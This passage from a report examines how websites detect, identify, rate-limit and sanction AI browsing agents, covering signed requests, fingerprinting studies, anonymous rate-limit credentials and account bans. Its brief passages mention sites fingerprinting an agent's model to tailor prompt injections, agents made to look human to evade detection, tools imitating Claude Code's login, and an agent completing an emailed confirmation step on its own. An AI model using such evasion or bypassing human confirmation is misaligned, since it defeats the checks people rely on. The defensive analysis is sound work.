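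Operators of local agents also have less reason to sign their agents' requests, because sites often cannot distinguish them from the customer's own. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, tells organisations not to expect all agents to arrive through a separate, signed channel.

### Which agents sign their requests

Signing was rare at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues reported the following for their 30 agents:

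- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI
- 7 published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges
- 6 explicitly used Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local IP addresses
- 1, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests

These counts come from public information and correspondence with developers, not from tests of the agents, so an agent could have identified itself without its developer documenting it. The figure of 21 also covers disclosure to the people an agent deals with, so it does not mean 21 agents were hiding their identity from websites.

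Several large companies started signing their traffic in 2026, though often only part of it. Google listed Google-Agent in its crawler documentation in March and published instructions for verifying it in May. Google calls the signing experimental, signs only some requests, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP address checks.

*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the change in web traffic. Muse had not previously identified itself, and Segura still saw relatively few signed requests. While Muse signs only some of its requests, a site cannot assume that an unsigned visitor resembling Muse is an impostor.

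As of late 2026, *AI agent bots*, a directory from Fingerprint, a company that helps sites recognise their visitors, lists 30 agents and agent platforms. It labels 13 "Signed", 3 "Verified" and 14 "Unknown". This group of 30 differs from the earlier one, so the increase from 1 to 13 is not a growth rate. Manus is in both groups and now signs at least some sessions. OpenAI's newer cloud agent, dots, is also labelled "Signed", while Muse is still "Unknown". Nine of the 14 unknown entries are coding tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and several of these run on the developer's own computer. Even a "Signed" label may cover only part of an agent's traffic. Shopify, for instance, turns on signing separately for each tool that uses its cloud browsers.

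Browser hosts can spread signing faster than individual agent makers can, because one host serves many operators. Browserbase and Hyperbrowser both have the "Signed" label. Browserbase compares its signed identity to a passport and acknowledges that its usefulness depends on how many parties accept it and can check it. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, DataDome checks them for its customers, and Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment systems on the same foundation.

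A scheme such as Web Bot Auth can protect an operator that signs all its requests, because a site can reject unsigned requests that use the operator's name. Wang and colleagues consider such voluntary schemes ineffective because some agents do not identify themselves, which is right if the aim is to find every agent.

### Cloudflare's signed agents

In August 2025, Cloudflare introduced a category called signed agents for websites that use its network. It already had a category for verified bots, such as a search crawler that works for its owner, but a signed agent generally takes its instructions from an end user. The platform that runs the agent's browser must sign the requests, and the agent must follow Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare promised that business customers would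 soon be able to set security rules for signed agents as a group.

Meunier and Major wanted Web Bot Auth to work between an agent and a site with no previous relationship. It does if the site only needs to recognise an agent that has visited before. But a site deciding whether to admit a new agent has no record of it, so it can consult Cloudflare's list instead.

The website Agent Community objects that Cloudflare's list makes the company a central gatekeeper. It says operators must apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. Agent Community accepts that these rules are useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers. They mostly burden small operators, whose signatures may be valid but whose agents have too little traffic to get on the list.

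### Permission manifests

An agent that identifies itself honestly may still not know what a site allows it to do. A robots.txt file can list pages the agent should avoid, but not which buttons it may click on the remaining pages. Marro and colleagues propose a second file, `agent-permissions.json`, for such rules. The site puts the file at a well-known address and can link to different rules from particular pages.

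The file can contain rules for parts of a page, guidelines in plain language, and links to APIs that do the same job. Dana's shop might include this rule, which follows the proposed format:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#save-address",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

An agent that followed the rule would ask Dana to confirm before clicking the button that saves a new address. Other example rules limit an agent to ten clicks per hour on a "Post" button, or require it to add "_bot" to the username when it creates an account. A link to an API could let the agent use the API instead of the screen, if its operator can get a credential.

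The proposal relies on voluntary compliance, as robots.txt does. Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would comply if they had the chance, and they hope sites can then concentrate on blocking the rest. They expect the file to appeal more to online shops and booking sites than to sites that depend on people seeing ads.

Signatures would help a site check some of the rules. The shop could count ErrandPal's signed requests to see whether its agents had exceeded an hourly limit. But the shop could not see whether Dana had confirmed the new address in ErrandPal's own window.

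## How services detect agents that do not identify themselves

When ErrandPal's agent works in Dana's own browser and does not sign its requests, nothing in those requests names it. The lamp shop can only infer the agent's presence from the visitor's technical traits and behaviour, a method called fingerprinting. It usually does this with a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort visits into groups such as "person" and "agent". The classifier produces a probability, whereas a signature ties a request to a particular key.

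Fingerprinting matters mainly on the screen path. A shop that issues API credentials already knows that software is making the requests, and an API call involves no typing or pointer movement to examine. The shop may still want to know whether an AI model or a fixed script is behind the call. *Proof-of-Agentness* proposes a challenge in which the service sends a long passage and a question about it, which should be easy for a language model but hard for a simple script. Eight models answered 96.5% of such questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). A correct answer is evidence that a model took part, but it doesn't identify the agent or its operator.

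### Network, browser and behaviour

A service receives some evidence before the page loads, including the visitor's IP address and the browser's first message in TLS, the protocol that sets up an encrypted connection. That message lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and optional features the browser supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the browser's software, and a tool called JA4 condenses them into a short code that the service can compare with codes from earlier visits. This helps detect a simple script that puts "Chrome" in its user-agent string, because its TLS message often doesn't match Chrome's. But a screen agent usually operates a real copy of Chrome or a closely related browser, so its message looks much like any other Chrome user's.

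Once a page loads, its JavaScript can read browser attributes such as screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. Each value may be common, but the combination can be distinctive. It often reveals a cloud agent, but a local agent usually has the attributes of its user's own computer.

The same code can record every key press, scroll and pointer movement, and when it happened. When Dana moves the pointer to the "Save" button, the browser reports many positions along the way. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested produced a single movement at the button, immediately followed by the click. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Several pasted text or filled a whole field at once, and those that pressed keys left less than 10 milliseconds between presses on average. The people in the study typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing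 the previous one.

These differences reveal more about the agent's tools than about its AI model. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) traced them to Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers. Playwright issues a click as a command, so it doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. A script with no AI model could leave similar traces if it used Playwright in the same way.

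### Seven agents and 56 students

To measure how well such traits work, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and replying to a forum thread. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site, so the researchers knew who had produced each record. They ran each of the seven agents about 1,000 times, divided equally among the tasks. They also recruited 56 undergraduates, who used their own computers and made 546 visits in total.

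The researchers calculated 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour from each visit. They trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the rest. Each classifier labelled visits as coming from a person or from a specific one of the seven agents.

The study's results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a classifier's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). A score of 1 means no errors. F1 was 0.822 with browser traits alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone, and 1.000 with both.

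The classifier scored lower on browser traits mainly because it confused agents with one another. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas browser agent, Browser Use and Claude's extension had identical browser fingerprints, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. No student had the same fingerprint as an agent, but the students had used their own computers and the local agents had used the researchers'. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could well have the same fingerprint in practice. For example, a local agent in Dana's browser could have the same fingerprint as Dana.

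Behaviour takes time to observe, and scores based on it alone kept improving for about three minutes. Scores based on both kinds of evidence stopped improving after about one minute. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour alone might reach its best accuracy only as the agent was finishing. A short task, such as changing a delivery address, might be over before then.

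The researchers also tested Cloudflare's free bot protection, which websites already use. They put their site behind it, turned on both of its controls for AI bots, and sent in the seven agents. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare's directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised the agent because Manus had identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks.

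The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven agents, but it had a large advantage because they had trained it on the same agents performing the same tasks on the same site. Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites and mainly target crawlers and AI assistants that fetch pages. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

Older detectors may also miss agents because they sort visitors into only two categories, people and bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth classified them all as bots. The researchers then trained new classifiers with "agent" as a third category, and these identified every agent session in the test data. The experiment used only one agent, and the researchers generated the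 bot sessions artificially.

### Two studies of several layers

Two studies from June 2026 compared more kinds of evidence. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents 30 times each on seven test pages. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Another had a quiz in which the hidden labels of the answer buttons did not match the visible text. For comparison, 30 people and three ordinary crawlers visited the same site.

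Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, also tested six agents, some local and some in the cloud, alongside ordinary automation tools. They collected 1,383 visits in January and February and left out behaviour to see how much a service could learn from technical traits alone. They made the human visits themselves, from two Linux computers.

| Study | People | Network and headers | Browser traits | Behaviour | All layers tested |
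|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students | not tested | 0.822 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 participants | TLS 0.744, headers 0.790 | not tested | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | the researchers | IP 0.540, TLS 0.415 | 0.931 | not tested | 0.993 |

The figures are F1 scores. They are not strictly comparable, because each study's classifier had a different list of visitors to choose from. Still, in all three studies, combining layers nearly eliminated the errors left by using network evidence or browser traits alone.

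The network results also suggest how a service could attribute an agent to the wrong company. In the test by Kang and colleagues, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical handshakes and headers. Classifiers that used only one of these layers got an F1 of zero for Google's Gemini agent, meaning they never identified it correctly. The agents' behaviour did distinguish the three. The order of encryption methods divided the six agents tested into two groups, but this probably reflected the processors of the machines they ran on.

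Fayolle and colleagues found that the IP address and TLS handshake together were enough to identify the cloud agents. ChatGPT Agent's handshake was unique in the sample. Local agents had the same IP addresses, and often the same handshakes, as the people who used the computers they ran on.

Browser traits then distinguished most of the local agents, even from people using the same machines. This result is better than the 0.822 in the earlier study, perhaps because Fayolle and colleagues collected some especially informative attributes, such as the browser's responses to a page's permission queries. The classifier may also have learned small differences in how the researchers set up each agent's browser.

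### Identifying the model behind an agent

A service that recognises an agent may still not know which AI model it uses. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's actions reveal the model. The researchers connected 14 models to the same agent software and gave each one 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. Code in the pages recorded clicks, key presses, scrolls and the pauses between them. The researchers summarised each session in 41 features and trained classifiers to identify the model from these features.

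The best classifier had an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The study's headline figure of 96% is for the model that was easiest to recognise, on one set of tasks, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. The most useful features were mostly about timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. The classifier needed a long session, as its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after 100.

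This information would help with accountability, because neither an OAuth log nor a Web Bot Auth signature normally identifies the model. But the classifier assumes that the visitor is an agent, so its scores don't include errors in telling agents from people. The results also depended heavily on the agent software. When the researchers trained a classifier on six models in one program and tested it on the same models in another, its F1 was between 0.10 and 0.21, about the same as guessing. Training on both programs raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored below 0.30.

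A malicious website could use the same method. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that if a site knew which model was visiting, it could choose a prompt injection that works well against that model. The agent would have no direct sign that the site had identified its model.

### How far the results carry

The classifier reached an F1 of 0.999 when it had already seen the same agents doing the same tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained it on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 for behaviour alone fell to 0.80 when the unseen task was the forum, 0.74 when it was shopping and 0.63 when it was flights. A real shop has many more page layouts than the study's website did.

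With browser traits included, the scores stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the agents ran on the same few computers in training and testing, so the scores may have held up partly because the detector recognised the researchers' machines. That would not help a shop detect an agent running on a customer's laptop.

The study by Kang and colleagues has the same problem. All 30 participants used the researchers' laptop, to protect their privacy. The classifier recognised people from the TLS handshake alone with an F1 of 0.966. A handshake contains no information about who is at the keyboard, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise the laptop or its connection. The score fell to 0.836 when the researchers removed the features most likely to identify the source.

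The perfect score for behaviour in that study may partly reflect which pages visitors opened, one of the features the classifier used. The researchers had asked people to complete every page, but four of the six agents skipped the last test page in all 30 runs. An ordinary shop would not have this clue, because it has no fixed list of pages that every customer must visit.

The human samples were also narrow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates do not represent everyone online. Their random split of the data may have put visits by the same student in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier than one using only people absent from the training data.

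The main classifiers in these studies also cannot correctly label new agents, because they can choose only from agents in their training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to detect when a model was new to the classifier. Their method worked better than chance for most models, but they still consider this an open problem.

Existing agents also change. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during the study by Wang and colleagues, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents and expect it to need regular updates. Developers can also make agents look more human. A service that relies on fingerprinting therefore has to keep collecting examples and retraining to stay accurate.

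### Why accurate detectors still flag many people

Even if a detector stayed as accurate outside the laboratory, many of its flags could be wrong. Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 sessions in a month and agents conduct 2% of them. If its detector catches 99% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human sessions, it will flag 19,800 agent sessions and 9,800 human ones, so about a third of its flags will be wrong.

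- There are 20,000 agent sessions, and the detector flags 19,800 of them.
- There are 980,000 human sessions, and the detector flags 9,800 of them.
- The shop has 29,600 flags in total, and 9,800 of them, or 33%, are wrong.

The detector is right about 99% of agents and 99% of people, yet a third of its flags fall on people. There are 49 human sessions for every agent session, so a small error rate among people produces a large number of errors. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions by agents, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

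share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The result changes considerably with the assumptions. The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the other two.

| Sessions by agents | False alarm rate | Agent sessions flagged | Human sessions flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,980 | 9,980 | 83% |
| 2% | 1% | 19,800 | 9,800 | 33% |
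| 2% | 0.1% | 19,800 | 980 | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 198,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

As agents become more common, a flag is more likely to be correct, but the number of people wrongly flagged hardly falls. When agents make up 20% of sessions, the shop still flags 8,000 human sessions a month. It could require stronger evidence before flagging a session, but it would then miss more agents.

The studies are too small to show whether a false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the classifier that used both kinds of evidence made no errors, but it was tested on only about 109 human visits (20% of 546). Even if those visits were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human visits would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 109 of them. At that rate, the shop in the example would wrongly flag about 26,000 human sessions, more than the number of agent sessions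 it detected. Researchers would need thousands of human visits from a wide range of people and devices to establish a rate as low as 0.1%.

### Who is likeliest to be misjudged

The 9,800 false alarms would probably be concentrated among some customers. If a detector flags someone because of an unusual computer or way of typing, it is likely to flag the same person again on the next visit. Those customers might be flagged nearly every time, while others might never be.

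People who use assistive technology have particular reason to worry that a detector could mistake their input for an agent's. Someone who navigates a page by keyboard may produce no pointer movement. Voice control may activate a button directly, and dictation software may insert a whole sentence at once. People without disabilities can leave similar traces, for example when a password manager fills in a login form or they paste an address from an email.

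The choice of human data makes such errors more likely. Choudhary and colleagues took theirs from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. One of their classifiers found every agent session from just two features: how often the pointer moved, and whether it jumped just before a click. The human data contained no typing or scrolling, so the researchers checked whether the difference in tasks explained their results. They could still detect agents after removing the typing and scrolling features, which makes it less likely that the detector was merely recognising CAPTCHAs. But without keyboard users in the sample, the study cannot show how the detector would treat a customer who never touches a mouse.

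There is little direct evidence on how agent detection affects people who use assistive technology. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how blind and visually impaired people log in to websites, found that a site can detect ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension. This does not show that detectors mistake ChromeVox users for agents. None of the detection studies above reports a separate false alarm rate for people who use assistive technology, so how often detectors make this mistake is unknown.

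A service that recognised screen reader software in order to protect its users by exempting them would be inferring a disability from a browser fingerprint, without the customer having chosen to disclose it. *Broken Access* treats the ability to detect screen readers as a threat, because an attacker could use it to single out blind people. A safer first step would be to test a detector with people who use assistive technology and measure how often it wrongly flags them before it affects anyone's account.

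## How services limit the volume of agent traffic

A service can limit traffic without deciding which visitors are agents, because a person who clicks at an ordinary pace should rarely reach a rate limit. This avoids much of the guesswork of fingerprinting.

Limits on request volume matter more with agents because agents can work much faster than people. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) compares a person who orders a pizza by clicking once every ten seconds with a program that makes all five requests for the order in one second. A website may have to serve thousands of these programs at once.

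### Token buckets and quotas

A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. (These tokens are just units in a count and have nothing to do with OAuth tokens.) Each client has a bucket that starts full, with *b* tokens. Each request uses one token, and the service adds *r* tokens per second until the bucket is full again. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request. In *t* seconds, a client can spend the tokens it started with and those the service adds, so:

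requests in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

With a bucket capacity of *b* = 10 and a refill rate of *r* = 1 per second, a client can make at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests in a minute, ten at once and the rest at one per second. If it continues at full speed, it can make only 60 in the next minute because the bucket starts empty. The capacity *b* sets the largest burst the service will accept, and *r* sets the long-run average rate.

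A token bucket allows slow, steady use, so the same client could make 86,410 requests in a day. A quota caps the total over a longer period, often a day or a month. With a daily quota of 5,000 requests, the client would have to stop after about 83 minutes at full speed.

On the API path, a service can keep one bucket for each OAuth token and a larger one for each application. ErrandPal's agent for Dana would then have its own limit within ErrandPal's overall limit. The service can also deduct several tokens from a bucket for a resource-intensive request, such as a search of the whole catalogue.

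When a client exceeds its limit, the service normally replies with the status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 30
```

When a service refuses a request because an agent has sent too many, it can include a Retry-After header with a wait time, such as 30 seconds. A well-behaved API agent waits that long and tries again. The program around the AI model can handle this without calling the model. Developers often add a random delay so that hundreds of agents refused at the same moment don't all retry together. Agents can ignore the header, so the service still has to refuse any that return early.

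A screen agent may never get this advice, because the browser receives the header but generally displays only the error page. An agent that works from screenshots can't see the number 30, so it might reload the page immediately and add to the load. The service can help by showing the waiting time on the page, where people can read it too.

### Which requests to count together

Suppose 1,000 ErrandPal users have screen agents comparing lamps at Dana's shop. Each agent makes one request every five seconds, so no single account's traffic looks high, but together they make 200 requests per second. The table shows what happens if the shop limits each account or address to one request per second and each operator to 50.

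| What the shop counts | Requests per second | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account | 0.2 | 1 | The shop accepts every request |
| Each address, with local agents in 1,000 homes | 0.2 | 1 | The shop accepts every request |
| Each address, with cloud agents sharing 20 addresses | 10 | 1 | The shop refuses 90% of requests |
| The operator | 200 | 50 | The shop refuses 75% of requests |

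Unlike a per-account limit, a per-operator limit caps ErrandPal's total traffic across accounts. But the shop can only apply one if it can tell which requests come from ErrandPal, for example by the client ID on the API path or a Web Bot Auth signature on the screen path. If ErrandPal's agents run locally and do not sign their requests, the shop may notice heavy traffic but cannot attribute it to ErrandPal.

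A per-operator limit can also block users who did nothing wrong. If one user's agent got stuck in a loop and made 50 requests per second, it could use up ErrandPal's whole allowance, and the other 999 users would get errors. A per-account limit would stop that agent first, so the shop needs both limits.

The load alone is a weak reason to give agents less capacity than their users, because 1,000 people each clicking once every five seconds would also make 200 requests per second, and the shop would welcome them. A better reason is that one operator's software can make many agents act at the same moment, such as when a sale opens. If each account had a full bucket of ten tokens, ErrandPal's 1,000 agents could make 10,000 requests at once without any of them exceeding its limit. Some services also limit agents for commercial reasons.

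### Limits on the screen path and their cost to people

With a per-account limit, a screen agent in Dana's browser can use up the allowance, causing Dana's next click to fail. The limit also doesn't apply to visitors who aren't logged in. A per-address limit covers those visitors, but many people may share an address. If 200 people in an office are browsing from one address, a limit of one request per second allows each of them an average of one request every 200 seconds. VPNs also route many customers' traffic through shared addresses, and Mozilla (2026) says that sites routinely block VPN users, partly because of per-address limits.

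The shop can instead limit particular actions, for example to three address changes per account per day. This is closer to what the shop wants to prevent than a limit on requests, because loading one page may take dozens of requests while saving an address may take only one. Few customers would reach the limit, though someone who moves house with several orders on the way might. Limits on login attempts affect more people. Cloudflare points out that they hinder attackers trying stolen passwords but also make logging in worse for everyone else.

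A virtual waiting room admits visitors at a pace the servers can handle and puts the rest in a queue. It works whether the visitors are people or agents, but everyone has to wait. People who visit the site themselves lose more time than those who send an agent and do something else meanwhile. An agent operator could also fill the queue with extra sessions unless the site allows only one place per account.

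Sites also use challenges such as CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare says these are especially difficult on phones, and Mozilla says bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people. If so, a CAPTCHA delays customers more than it delays agents. Many sites now ask visitors to give an email address, log in or turn off their VPN, which takes time and makes visitors easier to track across sites.

A confirmation step, such as a code sent to Dana's phone before the shop saves a new address, slows the agent to Dana's pace and gives Dana a chance to catch a mistake. But Dana also has to enter a code when typing the address by hand, and a customer whose phone is lost or broken cannot finish. If the shop sends the code by email and the agent can read Dana's email, the agent may be able to complete the step alone.

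### How anonymous rate-limited credentials work

A site normally has to recognise a visitor across requests to limit how many that visitor makes, which also lets the site track the visitor. An anonymous rate-limited credential lets a client show that it is within its limit without revealing its identity. This would be useful when thousands of ErrandPal's users browse through the same few cloud addresses without logging in.

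The existing technology is Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol. In Cloudflare's design for agents, Dana logs in to ErrandPal, which lets Dana's agent obtain a fixed number of tokens from an issuer, such as 100 per hour. One version uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. Simplified, it works as follows, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*:

1. The agent picks a random number *k* and a random factor *r*. It sends the issuer *k*·*r*^*e* mod *N*, where *e* and *N* are the issuer's public key.
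2. The issuer raises this number to its private exponent *d* and returns the result, which equals *k*^*d*·*r* mod *N*.
3. The agent divides by *r*. This leaves *k*^*d* mod *N*, the issuer's signature on *k*.
4. The agent sends *k* and the signature to the shop with a request. The shop checks the signature and refuses the request if it has seen *k* before.

Dana's agent can therefore make at most 100 requests per hour with these tokens. The issuer never sees *k*, so it could not identify Dana's token even if it compared records with the shop.

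Cloudflare identifies three drawbacks of these tokens. Issuing 1,000 tokens takes about 500 KB of data. An agent cannot safely use one token at two sites, because the sites could link the visits. And if a site detects an attack, it can refuse that request but cannot cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the first two problems. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a single credential that a client can present a fixed number of times, with no way to link one presentation to another. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 presentations, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster existing type. An ARC credential still can't be revoked.

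*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) proposes a credential, called an ACT, that contains a hidden balance and allows a form of revocation. If Dana's agent has three credits and a request uses one, the agent proves to the shop that it has enough credit without revealing the balance. The shop then returns a new credential with two credits, again without seeing the number. If the shop could see the balance, it could give Dana an unusual one and recognise Dana by it later.

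The shop can cut off the agent by not returning a new credential. It can also deduct more credits for suspicious requests. With ACT, the agent has to wait for each new credential before making its next request, whereas ARC allows several requests at once. In Cloudflare's tests, checking and renewing an ACT credential took a server about 1.8 milliseconds. At that speed, the 200 requests per second in the example would occupy roughly a third of one processor core.

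### Drafts and deployments

Apple has used Privacy Pass since 2022 for Private Access Tokens, which let sites rate-limit visitors without identifying them. Mozilla accepts the tokens as evidence that rate limits can work, but objects to relying on a device's manufacturer to vouch for its hardware and software. The search company Kagi also uses Privacy Pass to let people search privately.

In July 2026, the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on a newer type of credential, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC). According to the history of its draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. Without that protection, someone could store today's presentations of a credential and link them years later with a quantum computer. Patton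 (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that a quantum computer could forge the older Privacy Pass tokens but could not connect a used token to the person who received it.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) was still an individual proposal in its February 2026 drafts. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google are exploring using ACT to limit AI agents. Cloudflare has built a small demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and spends them through MCP.

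A broader proposal is Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others began to design at a workshop in May 2026. A site that already knows Dana, such as a newspaper Dana subscribes to, gives Dana's browser an endorsement. The browser later exchanges the endorsement at the lamp shop for a credential with a usage limit. The shop learns that one of the sites it trusts has endorsed the visitor, but not which one. Each endorsement works only once at the shop, so Dana can't reuse it to get another credential.

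The underlying drafts call this architecture MoLE. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an agent can present its user's credential, which does not reveal whether the user or the agent made the request. If the agent misbehaves, the user loses access. Mozilla suggests that an agent operator could instead issue endorsements to its own agents, and each site could choose whether to accept them. The drafts are individual proposals from July 2026, and *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) includes ACT as one of three possible credential designs, none of them final.

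These credentials let a shop limit each agent but make it harder to limit an operator. In the 1,000-agent example, every agent would be within its own allowance, and a shop that couldn't see who had endorsed the agents couldn't attribute their combined 200 requests per second to ErrandPal. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a version for bots that can reveal the endorser but not the individual bot. A shop could then set a combined limit for all agents that ErrandPal endorsed. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the shop couldn't audit or block a particular bot by its credential, and that a bot could collect several credentials if registering took little money or effort.

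### How much traffic comes from agents

The largest published figures cover far more than agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that non-human traffic passed 50% of internet traffic in 2026, based on data from Cloudflare's network. They call this "agent traffic", but it includes search crawlers and other automated programs.

Cloudflare has a narrower category, "user action", for AI bots that access pages as part of a user's task. It reports that this traffic grew more than 15-fold in 2025. However, all AI bots other than Google's main crawler together made only 4.2% of requests for web pages that year, and user action was only part of that share. Cloudflare must recognise a bot to count it in this category, so the figures probably miss many local agents.

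HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, tries to count agents that click links and fill in forms. Fortune (2026) reports that HUMAN put their annual growth at 7,851%, or about 80-fold. The growth started from a very small base, and agents still made up only about 2% of the traffic HUMAN observed, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*.

HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that agent traffic rose 27% in August and that the company's customers blocked 21.9% of it. Two local agents, Perplexity's Comet browser and Claude's Chrome extension, produced about 63% of the total. If these figures are typical, most agent traffic comes from local agents, which are the hardest kind to count by operator. Product and search pages received 80% of the traffic and checkout pages 2.1%, so a general limit on requests would mostly slow down browsing.

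HUMAN detects agents partly by their behaviour, so it can count some that do not identify themselves. But it gives no error rate, and false alarms can inflate the count. In the earlier example of a shop where 2% of sessions come from agents, the detector would overstate the number of agent sessions by 48%. HUMAN also publishes percentages without absolute volumes, and the websites that buy its products may not represent the wider web.

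Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, found that AI bots made up only 1% to 1.5% of bot traffic to US commerce sites in late 2025. It also found that agent traffic fell after the late-November sales, while overall AI bot traffic grew. HUMAN's monthly figures rose in June 2026 and fell in July before the jump in August. A shop setting limits would do better to measure its own traffic. For API agents, it can count each application's requests from its logs.

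## What happens to a customer's account when an agent is detected

A rate limit only slows an agent down. To stop one, a service has to act against something it can identify, such as ErrandPal's client ID on the API path. On the screen path, if the agent doesn't sign its requests, the lamp shop may know only that they came from a session on Dana's account, so it acts against the account.

The shop's contract is also with Dana, who accepted its terms when she opened the account. Such terms usually make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts. ErrandPal's operator may never have agreed to those terms and may have no account for the shop to close. The shop could write to the operator or sue it, but it would first have to identify the company, and either step takes much longer than blocking a session.

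As a result, customers can pay for decisions that they didn't make. Dana chose to use ErrandPal but cannot make it sign its requests.

### From a warning to a ban

The possible responses differ mainly in how much the customer loses.

| Response | Effect on the customer | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sees a notice | Amazon's popup for users of Meta's Muse, September 2026 |
| Challenge | Has to pass a check or log in again | Some sites that recognise Opulent's cloud browser |
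| Blocked action | The agent's task fails | Amazon's block of Muse, which came with the popup |
| Forced logout | Loses the session and may have trouble logging back in | WeChat on phones with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, December 2025 |
| Suspension | Loses access until the service restores it | Google's coding tool Antigravity, February 2026 |
| Ban | Loses the account unless the service reverses the decision | Anthropic's Claude subscriptions, January 2026 |

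In the last two cases, AI companies acted against their own subscribers. A subscription usually costs a flat monthly fee and covers the provider's own apps, while developers who use the API pay for each token. Some people connected outside agent software, such as OpenCode and OpenClaw, to their subscriptions. The software reused the login token meant for the provider's own coding tool, so it could run for hours at the flat fee.

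In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking third-party tools that imitated its coding tool, Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer there, said that abuse filters had automatically banned some subscribers' accounts and that the company was reversing those bans. The next month, Google cut off subscribers who had used OpenClaw with Antigravity. Varun Mohan of Google said the extra load had made the service worse for others. He acknowledged that some users had not known this was against the rules and promised them a way to regain access.

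These subscribers' software presented a valid OAuth token and did not act through a screen. The token identified the provider's own application, so the provider could again act only against the customer's account.

### Amazon's block of Muse

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the United States in early September 2026, and it reached 730,000 downloads within five days, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes it as a cloud agent that runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser. Muse exchanges structured data with Shopify and the payments company Stripe, but fills in forms as a person would on other sites, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*.

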